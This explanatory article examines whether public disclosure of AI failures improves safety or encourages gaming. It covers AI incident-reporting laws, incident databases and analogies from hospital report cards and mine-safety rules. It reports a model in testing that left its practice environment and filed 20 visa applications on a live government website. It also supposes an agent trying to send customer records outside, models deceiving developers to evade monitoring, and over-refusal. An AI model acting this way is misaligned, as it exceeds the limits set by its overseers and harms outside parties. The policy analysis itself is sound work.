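# Does Public Disclosure of AI Failures Improve Safety or Encourage Gaming?

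## What is disclosed about AI failures, and who sees it

AI companies learn about their systems' failures mainly from incidents during use and from tests that reveal unwanted behaviour. Some of this information reaches the public, some goes only to a government office, and some never leaves the company. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to set out in law which failures developers must report and to whom.

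AI policy researchers disagree about whether publishing AI failures makes the systems safer. Publication gives a developer a reason to fix its failures, but also a reason to game the reported figures, which means improving them without improving what they are meant to measure. People in medicine have argued over the same question for more than thirty years, since New York began publishing how many heart patients died at each of its hospitals.

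### Incidents, near misses and evaluation results

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit that someone set for it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a model being tested at Anthropic could not load a practice copy of a government form. The model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, but the event still counts as an incident because the model left the practice environment to which Anthropic had confined it.

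A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) tries to copy customer records to an outside server, and a firewall blocks the transfer. No customer is harmed, but the engineers learn that only the firewall prevented a leak.

An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of a model's abilities or behavior, run by the developer or an outsider. For example, a developer might ask a new model 200 questions about growing a dangerous virus and count the answers that would help a trained biologist. Another example is the share of trials in which a model cheats on a programming task.

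The line between an incident and an evaluation result is not always clear. The visa filings happened during a test, but they were an incident because officials at a real department received them. If a tester builds a scenario to tempt a model into deceiving its overseers, and the model does so only within that scenario, that is an evaluation result. Developers have far more control over evaluation results than over incidents, because they choose which tests to run and when to stop. Incidents are unplanned, and an outsider may notice them first.

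### Two choices that people confuse

Any disclosure scheme must settle whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory and who can read the result. Public disclosure makes the information available to anyone, while confidential reporting sends it to a regulator or another trusted body that does not publish the individual report. Commentators often confuse mandatory reporting with publication, but a law can require a company to file a report that is then kept confidential.

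Disclosure can be mandatory or voluntary, and either kind can be public or confidential. New York's hospital figures are mandatory and public, while the incident reports that American states now require from AI developers are confidential. Anthropic chose to tell the public about the visa applications. A developer can also choose to tell a federal agency confidentially about a near miss. A study of published hospital death rates is direct evidence about public disclosure, but only indirect evidence about a rule under which one government office reads the reports.

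### The rules in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at "frontier" developers, meaning those that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates. The European Union imposes its own reporting duties, and three US federal agencies have issued voluntary practices.

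| Rule | Who reports | What | How fast | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | The Office of Emergency Services and government bodies to which the state passes the report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services and government bodies it chooses |
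| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers; large ones also undergo audits from 2028 | Critical safety incidents; yearly audit reports | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk; audits within 30 days of receipt | State officials for incidents; anyone for the redacted audit |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
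| US federal practices (October 2026) | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, if they choose | Control incidents and near misses | No binding deadline | Affected parties, federal agencies and the public, as the developer decides |

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It has four limbs:

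- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

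A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Of the four criteria, only deception can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. On a plain reading, the visa filings meet none of the four, because nobody was hurt and Hoefer's account mentions no attempt to deceive Anthropic. The blocked theft of customer records would not qualify either, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. None of the three state laws covers near misses as a class.

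The deadlines differ in length and in when they start running. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* section of the statute, New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A developer there therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its internal inquiry open. Neither period starts until the developer notices something, so every deadline depends on the detection rate, the share of true incidents that the responsible organisation spots.

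California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists and citizens can't use those laws to obtain them. California's reporting portal, described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), accepts confidential submissions from developers and the public. Outsiders may eventually see a yearly summary. The section of SB 53 reproduced by CounselStack requires Cal OES to send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries start in 2028.

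By contrast, before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* impose the same duty from January. The developer may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. Neither specifies which tests a developer must run. Companies give the state confidential assessments of models they use only internally, normally every three months.

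So the same statutes make public the material developers control most and keep incident reports private. People arguing for or against disclosure laws often overlook this. The strongest worry about gaming, that companies will pick flattering tests, therefore applies to the material that is made public.

The penalties cover fewer developers than the duty to report does. The New York State Senate's *Violations* section lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must file the same incident reports but face no penalty under that section for withholding them. The article gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

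Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an outside audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed form, which predates the governor's signature. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with no shared financial interest, may not make the fee depend on the findings, and must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and published assessments, and examines its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.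 Incident reports are not made public, as is the case elsewhere. A summary of the signed law by the software distributor Carahsoft gives the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines for these reports as the engrossed bill.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the American statutes, which mostly require casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One wrongful rejection by a biased hiring system could qualify.

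Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, credit or policing, to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 if the incident is widespread or has disrupted critical infrastructure. Most high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them by more than a year.

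Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. The authorities that receive these reports must follow confidentiality rules, and the Act does not require them to publish individual reports.

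The United States has no comparable federal statute. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public, unless a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule triggers one. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. These rules protect shareholders and people whose data leaked, so they cover an AI failure only when it is also a material cybersecurity incident or a breach of personal data.

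In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to fill part of the gap with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" excludes cases in which an attacker steered the agent, for example by hiding commands in a web page that it reads. The agencies count those as attacks on the system and want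 to separate them from cases in which the system itself caused the problem.

The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company feels the effects. The NSA (2026) press release announcing the practices describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts". The practices also define a near miss as an occurrence that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. As Hoefer points out, the visa filings fit the federal definition of a control incident well. The blocked theft of customer records would be at least a near miss. The federal practices therefore cover the everyday failures from which engineers could learn most, but no one has to follow them. The state laws bind developers only when something terrible, or close to it, has happened.

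This may change soon. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. In November, a bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work. The three states have left room for a federal scheme. In each, a developer can satisfy the state's incident-reporting rule by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter.

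### Three public databases

Official reports are not public, so anyone who wants to count AI incidents has to use collections kept by private groups and one international organisation. Three of these collections are widely used.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020 and belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news article, through a web form. Editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident, adds to one already on file, or should be left out. A single incident can therefore have dozens of reports.

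AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019 as a project of the British communications adviser Charlie Pownall. Volunteers find and write up its entries, and readers can propose more. It covers system failures as well as controversies, such as a public dispute over a surveillance contract.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched its monitor in 2023 and now calls it the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The process is mostly automated. Software scans news from around the world, picks out articles about AI going wrong, groups those that describe the same event, and sorts the events by type of harm. The OECD defines a "hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is somewhat broader than a near miss.

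An entry made by any of the three routes normally begins with something already public, most often a news story. An event that a developer reports confidentially to the California or New York state government does not enter the databases unless the company or a journalist also makes it public, which limits what the databases can compare.

### Why hospitals are the comparison

The AI laws are too new to have a track record. New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, and California has not yet issued its first yearly summary. Heart surgery offers decades of results, and *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) traces the history. From the 1950s, surgeons kept records of their own operations and discussed deaths and complications at closed meetings, held to learn rather than assign blame. In 1989, after administrative data had shown wide differences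 in results, New York became the first jurisdiction to mandate public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes.

New York's health department at first published death rates only by hospital. The newspaper Newsday wanted the figures for individual surgeons, sued under the state's Freedom of Information Law, and won in 1991. The RAISE Act exempts AI incident reports from that law, so a newspaper could not use the law to obtain a developer's filings.

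Publications like this, which compare hospitals or surgeons by their results, are called report cards. Other states and countries copied New York's, and the United Kingdom began publishing results for named surgeons after an inquiry into the deaths of children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Report cards are useful to researchers for several reasons. Some states published them and others did not, so researchers can compare the two groups. The main outcome, death in hospital or within 30 days of the operation, is hard to dispute. Most importantly, the hospitals counted every operation, not only the ones that went badly. That count is the exposure, the amount of activity in which something could have gone wrong, and researchers need it to turn a number of deaths into a rate.

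A bypass operation in 2005 was much like one in 2004, whereas AI developers replace their models several times a year. Developers also choose among tests, products and release dates, rather than among patients as surgeons do. But critics of AI disclosure worry about the same incentive that New York's surgeons faced when their reputations depended on a published number they could partly control.

### How risk adjustment works

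A raw death rate punishes the hospital that takes the sickest patients. Risk adjustment corrects an outcome figure for how sick the patients were to begin with. New York's analysts fit a statistical model to the records of all heart-surgery patients in the state, and the model gives each patient a probability of dying based on age, heart function, other illnesses and so on. Adding up those probabilities for one hospital gives its expected deaths. Three patients with risks of 1%, 2% and 9%, for example, contribute 0.12 expected deaths between them. The published figure is then:

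**risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate**

Two hypothetical hospitals each operate on 500 patients in a state where 3% of such patients die. At the first, 15 patients die, a raw rate of 3%. Its patients were very ill and the model predicted 20 deaths, so its adjusted rate is 15 ÷ 20 × 3%, or 2.25%. At the second, 10 patients die, a raw rate of 2%, but its patients were healthier and the model predicted 8 deaths, so its adjusted rate is 10 ÷ 8 × 3%, or 3.75%. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reverses the hospitals' ranking. With so few deaths, the two extra at the second hospital could be due to chance alone, which is why New York prints a margin of error beside each rate.

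The correction for how ill patients are can only be as accurate as the hospitals' own records. A surgeon who doubts that it fully accounts for a gravely ill patient's risk may prefer not to operate.

Nobody can yet do this calculation for AI incidents. The reporting forms that California, New York and Illinois prescribe cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. They do not cover how many people or agents were using the model at the time, or for what kind of work. A state office that received five reports from one developer and one from another could not tell from the forms whether the first developer's models were more dangerous or just used more.

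## The argument that publication makes developers safer

Even without reliable incident rates, publication could make AI safer if companies take more care when outsiders can see their failures. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the independent testing organisation METR, thinks they would. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He called for stricter reporting requirements for incidents and near misses, more disclosure of how fast models are gaining abilities, and independent checks on companies' safety plans.

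On a different point, Sean McGregor, who led the AI Incident Database project, argued when the database opened that AI companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no shared record of them. He held up aviation as the model because it has long recorded its failures to prevent them through better design.

Some researchers accept much of this reasoning without wanting every report made public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that reporting would raise awareness of risks, push less cautious developers to invest more in safety, and show policymakers where to act. But it proposes sending accounts of incidents and near misses only to governments, independent experts and developers that contribute their own reports. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues for collecting reports after release because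 the most serious risks often emerge only then and private companies hold most of the evidence.

### Routes from publication to safety

*Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) describes two ways that measuring quality in medicine could improve it. People can use the figures to choose better providers, or providers can change how they work.

Customers can reduce harm by switching to safer products, even if no provider improves. Suppose two AI agents each handle a million tasks a month, and one wrecks a customer's files 20 times while the other does so 40 times. If customers move 400,000 tasks from the worse agent to the better one, the monthly total falls from 60 to 52. But customers will only switch if they find the figures, understand them and care about them. Berwick and his co-authors thought that most people choosing among health providers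 lacked the skill, knowledge or motivation. A bank buying an AI agent is probably better placed than a patient who needs an operation. But a job applicant rejected by a hiring model never chose it and can't switch to another.

Change within the organisation doesn't depend on losing customers. Judith Hibbard, a health-policy researcher who studied a public hospital report in Wisconsin in the early 2000s, argued that hospitals respond more to concern for their reputation than to lost business. Professional pride can also motivate change. An engineer who has asked for better monitoring and been turned down has a stronger case once a rival publishes a lower failure rate. AI companies also compete for a small pool of researchers, and Benton's departure shows that some of them will leave over safety. Berwick and colleagues saw a limit to this pathway too, because many health organisations that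 wanted to improve lacked the capacity. In 2003 they concluded that neither pathway worked reliably.

Publication can also help developers that were not involved in the failure. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications on a live government website, other developers could check whether their own practice environments had a route to the open internet. A confidential scheme can share such a lesson only with its members, while a public account also reaches start-ups, university laboratories and companies in countries without a scheme.

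Regulators and investors can also respond to published failures, regulators by investigating and investors by selling their shares. Both could do the same with a confidential report if they received one, but publication lets voters and journalists see whether the regulator acted.

All of these routes require somebody to use the information. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when people use the facts in decisions they already make, and the organisation notices those decisions and responds. Los Angeles restaurants, for example, post a hygiene grade in the window, where diners see it as they decide whether to go in. A restaurant with a C can notice that it is losing customers. An AI safety result deep in a long technical document is much less likely to affect a purchase, even if it is accurate.

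### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that good companies will disclose even if no law requires it, and that their disclosures will force the rest to follow. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five developers test how often their agents resist hijacking attempts, and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer got which. They pay more for a safer agent, and they assume that any developer that doesn't publish its score has the average score of all those that don't publish.

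| Scores of the silent developers | Score buyers assume for each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The developers with 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The developer with 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The developer with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

If every developer stays silent, the two best are worse off, so they publish. This lowers the average score of the developers still silent, which gives the next-best developer a reason to publish. In the end, only one developer is silent, and it gains nothing by this because buyers know it scored 10.

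The same reasoning works with any number of developers. In any group that stays silent, the best developer scores above the group's average and so does better by disclosing. If real markets worked this way, nobody would need to compel disclosure. But many sellers stay silent, and the reasons are a central issue in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research.

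Unravelling is complete only if disclosures are truthful and cost nothing, buyers understand them, and buyers know that each company has the information. Each of these conditions can fail for AI developers.

Publishing an account of how an agent got around its controls may help attackers, give a plaintiff's lawyer something to quote, or reveal a trade secret. Suppose these harms are equivalent to a loss of 15 points for each developer in the example. The developers with 90, 70 and 50 still publish. The developer with 30 would be left with 15 if it published, but gets 20, the average of the last two scores, if it stays silent. It therefore doesn't publish, and buyers cannot tell it from the developer that scored 10. Even a modest loss from publishing protects the worst performers, whose results buyers most need to see.

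Buyers may also be unsure whether a silent developer has run the test. Suppose each developer is equally likely to have any of the five scores, and buyers know only that there is an even chance that it has tested its agent. An untested agent would score 50 on average. If developers that scored 30 or 10 stay silent, the average for all silent developers is about 41, because most of them have not run the test. A developer that scored 30 then does better by staying silent. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can also skip the test and truthfully say that it has no result.

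It is hard to check whether a score is truthful when the developer designs the test, runs it and reports the result. Even an accurate score may come from an easy test, since the state laws let the developer choose the tests.

Buyers may not agree on which score is better. A model that excels at finding software flaws appeals to a company's security team but alarms a regulator. Some customers want a model that refuses any doubtful request, while others complain that such a model refuses too much. Without a shared ranking, nobody can say which developers should disclose first.

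The argument applies less well to incidents than to evaluation results. A developer with a good test score can publish it, but a developer that has had no incidents cannot easily prove it. Buyers can't tell whether it had no incidents or failed to notice them, so they have little reason to treat silence about incidents as an admission.

Advocates of disclosure laws can cite these failures as a reason to legislate, since a law can supply some of what the market lacks. It can require every developer to run the same test, send in an outside auditor and punish false reports. But publication would still burden developers, and they could report only the incidents they detect.

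### What happened when mines had to tell investors

Some of the best evidence from outside medicine concerns American mines. In April 2010, an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous 18 months, according to Condon's *Rules Would Require More Environmental Risk Disclosure in Mining*. A senator from the state then had a disclosure rule added to the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law.

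The rule applies to mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Their periodic financial reports must include specified safety violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). The owners must also file a Form 8-K, a notice of important news for investors, when they receive certain orders from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). These include imminent-danger orders, which signal an especially serious breach.

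MSHA was already publishing the same safety records on its website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could measure the effect of showing investors information that was already public. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, they compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not registered and were therefore exempt from the rule. The sample included 151 registered owners, according to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

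The comparison group matters because safety might have changed everywhere after the explosion. Suppose inspectors wrote 100 citations per 1,000 inspection hours at both kinds of mine before the rule, and 90 at the unregistered mines afterwards. Only a fall below 90 at the registered mines would count as an effect of the rule. The researchers found that, relative to the unregistered mines, citations per inspection hour fell about 11%, to about 80 in this example, and injuries fell 13%. In an earlier version of the paper by Christensen and colleagues, both falls were about 11%.

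Mine operators report the injuries at their own mines, so part of that fall could be under-reporting. Citations are harder to manipulate because government inspectors write them, and they are counted per hour of inspection, so fewer visits alone would not lower the figure. Productivity at the registered mines also fell by 0.9% relative to the others, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. That suggests their owners spent time and labour on safety, since hiding injuries would not obviously reduce productivity.

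The weak point is the assumption that registered and unregistered mines would have had similar safety trends without the rule. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, and the disaster may have frightened other listed owners more than private ones. If so, some of the improvement could have happened anyway.

Christensen and his co-authors think investors' greater awareness explains the improvement. When a company disclosed an imminent-danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds' ownership of its shares fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. Socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly. The typical share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company also reported it on Form 8-K. The data were the same in both places, but investors were used to reading SEC filings and many may not have known about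 the website. This is close to what Fung, Graham and Weil would predict.

By contrast, the case study *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* compared a mining company's share price with a peer's when the company published its periodic safety disclosures, and found no significant difference in returns. This result is preliminary and comes from one company. It also concerns scheduled reports, whereas the larger study's share-price result concerns Form 8-K notices, so both findings could be right.

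The mine study is good evidence that disclosure can change conduct when it reaches people with power over a company. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no agency comparable to MSHA inspects developers and records its findings. The rule also left out mine owners that did not file with the SEC. Woody objected that it therefore could not achieve mine safety across the industry, and that it imposed costs on only some companies.

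AI companies that file with the SEC must already disclose "material" risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this requirement covers harm to other people, by comparing 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with the filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the companies had not named that type of risk either before the incident or in the next report after it. The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of news. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

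Alphabet's filings, for instance, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Investors have little reason to ask about the second type of harm because it may never cost the company anything.

General warnings can also become less informative as more companies issue them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches until 2011, when SEC guidance led companies to warn of such risks whatever their exposure. The mine rule avoided this problem by requiring owners to report particular events that a government inspector had recorded. Some researchers have proposed that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K too. Investors would learn of particular failures,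 but someone would have to define which ones count, and companies outside the SEC's jurisdiction would have no duty to file.

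## The argument that publication teaches developers to game the record

Government inspectors wrote the citations in the mine study, whereas AI developers choose most of their own tests and count most of their own incidents. Sceptics of publication think companies in this position will learn to improve the record instead of the product.

Their argument draws on two warnings from the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the first at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Central banks hoped to steer the economy by setting targets for the money supply. Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What Is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) explained that the pattern may be real but depends on the institutions that existed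 when the data were collected. Once a government uses a number to control people, they have a reason to behave differently.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further, writing that the more officials rely on a number, the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Some forces raised it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the figure misleading. In other places the practice distorted sentencing as well as the figure, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old burglaries, probably including some that the burglar had not committed.

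If Goodhart's law holds for AI, published safety scores will become less informative as companies learn to target them. If Campbell's law also holds, the companies' products or practices could become less safe too, which is a much stronger reason not to publish.

### How a reward for one task can harm another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how such gaming could happen without any cheating. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

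In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. The employer pays a fixed wage and can add a bonus for measured results. The worker doesn't mind a certain amount of work, and an hour is equally tiring on either task.

Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and divides the hours as the employer asks. With even a small bonus, only hours on the measured task earn extra money, so the worker drops the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If a renovation done without care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

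When the worker has some motivation to do both tasks anyway, a bonus can be worthwhile. If measurement is exact, or the worker doesn't mind financial risk, its best size is:

**best bonus = value of measured work − (unmeasured work displaced × value of unmeasured work)**

Each term refers to one more hour on the measured task. Suppose that hour is worth 10 and takes half an hour away from other work worth 30 an hour. The best bonus is then 10 − 15 = −5, so the employer should discourage the measured task. If an hour on either task instead makes the other easier, the displaced amount is negative and the best bonus is larger than 10.

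Publication can act like a bonus, because a good published figure brings customers and praise. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some stop its public chatbot from giving dangerous help, and the company publishes the chatbot's failure rate. The others keep its internal agents within their limits, and the company publishes nothing about those agents. The first engineer on the chatbot prevents 10 incidents a year, the next 9, and so on down to 1, because engineers fix the easiest problems first. On the internal agents, the first engineer prevents 20, the next 18, and so on down to 2. All the incidents are equally harmful.

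| Value to the company of preventing a chatbot incident, compared with an internal one | Engineers on chatbot | Engineers on internal agents | Chatbot incidents prevented | Internal incidents prevented | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 7 | 27 | 98 | 125 |
| 2 times | 5 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 times | 6 | 4 | 45 | 68 | 113 |
| 6 times | 8 | 2 | 52 | 38 | 90 |

A company that cares equally about all incidents puts three engineers on the chatbot and prevents 125 incidents. Publication makes chatbot incidents matter more to the company, so it moves more engineers to the chatbot. In the last row, every figure the company publishes is true and it prevents almost twice as many chatbot incidents as before, yet 35 more incidents happen overall.

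Publication would help if the company had been neglecting the chatbot. With all ten engineers on internal agents, the company would prevent 110 incidents, and moving five of them to the chatbot would raise the total to 120. Publication could also persuade the company to hire more engineers. In the last row, though, the company would need three more engineers on internal agents to prevent more than the original 125 incidents.

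Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks would not draw effort away from the others. A developer could split the work between two teams in the same way, but its managers would still decide how many people to put on each.

Their model is about pay, but Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found the same pattern when the United States began publishing quality measures for nursing homes. Scores improved on the published measures and worsened on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that spending on quality had fallen, so the homes had probably moved effort from one kind of care to another.

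### Why a provider might turn away hard cases

Surgeons can also improve their figures by changing whom they treat. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might do this even when the state adjusts for risk.

Surgeons can often see risks in a patient that the state's formula doesn't account for. Suppose the formula gives each of 100 patients a 4% chance of dying, but the surgeon can see that 50 of them are frail and face a 6% risk, while the other 50 face 2%. A surgeon who operates on all 100 can expect 4 deaths, the same number the formula predicts. A surgeon who refuses the frail patients can expect 1 death where the formula predicts 2, which halves the surgeon's published rate without the surgeon operating any better.

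Weak surgeons have another reason to avoid very sick patients, and even a perfect formula for adjusting results to patients' risk would not remove it. If skill matters most for very sick patients, a weak surgeon who treats only healthier ones will get results almost as good as an excellent surgeon's, and readers of the report card won't be able to tell the two apart.

Even if the formula is right on average, a surgeon with few patients can fall to the bottom of the table after two or three unlucky deaths. That hurts the surgeon's reputation more than an equally lucky year helps it. Very sick patients make the results more variable, so a cautious surgeon will avoid them.

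Publication could also help the sickest patients, who gain the most from finding an excellent surgeon. The best surgeons have less reason to refuse them. Some very sick patients might even benefit from being turned away, if surgeons had been operating too readily. Theory alone cannot establish which effect is larger, but Dranove and colleagues found worse outcomes overall in New York and Pennsylvania.

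A simpler reason for AI developers to avoid hard cases is that nobody yet adjusts incident counts for difficulty. A company whose agents manage hospital pharmacies could report more serious incidents than one whose agents book restaurants, even if the pharmacy agents are much more reliable.

In 2005, Rachel Werner and David Asch, physicians at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a broader list of unintended consequences. A summary of their work, *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, includes the avoidance of sick patients and two problems that can affect patients whom doctors do accept. Doctors may pursue a target rate for a treatment even when it is wrong for the patient, and they may give less weight to patients' wishes and their own clinical judgment. Similarly, a developer that publishes how often its model refuses dangerous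 requests could train it to refuse a nurse's ordinary question about overdoses.

### Four forms of gaming

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe several ways that over-optimising a metric can go wrong. Four forms of gaming matter most for published safety records.

Selection means choosing which cases enter the record. Lu (2023) called this "cherry picking" in testimony to the US Senate. An AI developer could test ten versions of a model and publish only the best score, or decline to sell its agents for dangerous work.

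Data manipulation changes how cases already in the record are coded, timed or defined, or leaves them out. For *Chances and risks of publication of quality data*, Heller and Schwappach (2012) held discussion groups with 15 nurses and 8 physicians in Switzerland. Participants worried that hospitals would gloss over figures they collected themselves. They also pointed out that a hospital caring for dying patients will have a higher death rate than one that quickly moves them elsewhere. These were fears, not observations of what hospitals did, but *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites research that found substantial under-reporting by American nursing homes. An AI developer could record a model's deception as the result of a test designed to elicit it, and the three state laws do not count deception in such tests as a critical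 safety incident.

Teaching to the test means working on what the published measure covers and neglecting the rest. The engineers who moved to the chatbot did this honestly. Campbell described a cruder version in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' progress taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test. An AI developer could train its model on questions much like those in a well-known safety test and neglect dangers the test doesn't cover.

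An AI developer could game the record by not looking for bad news. For example, it could leave its internal agents unmonitored, so that it never discovers an incident and no reporting deadline starts.

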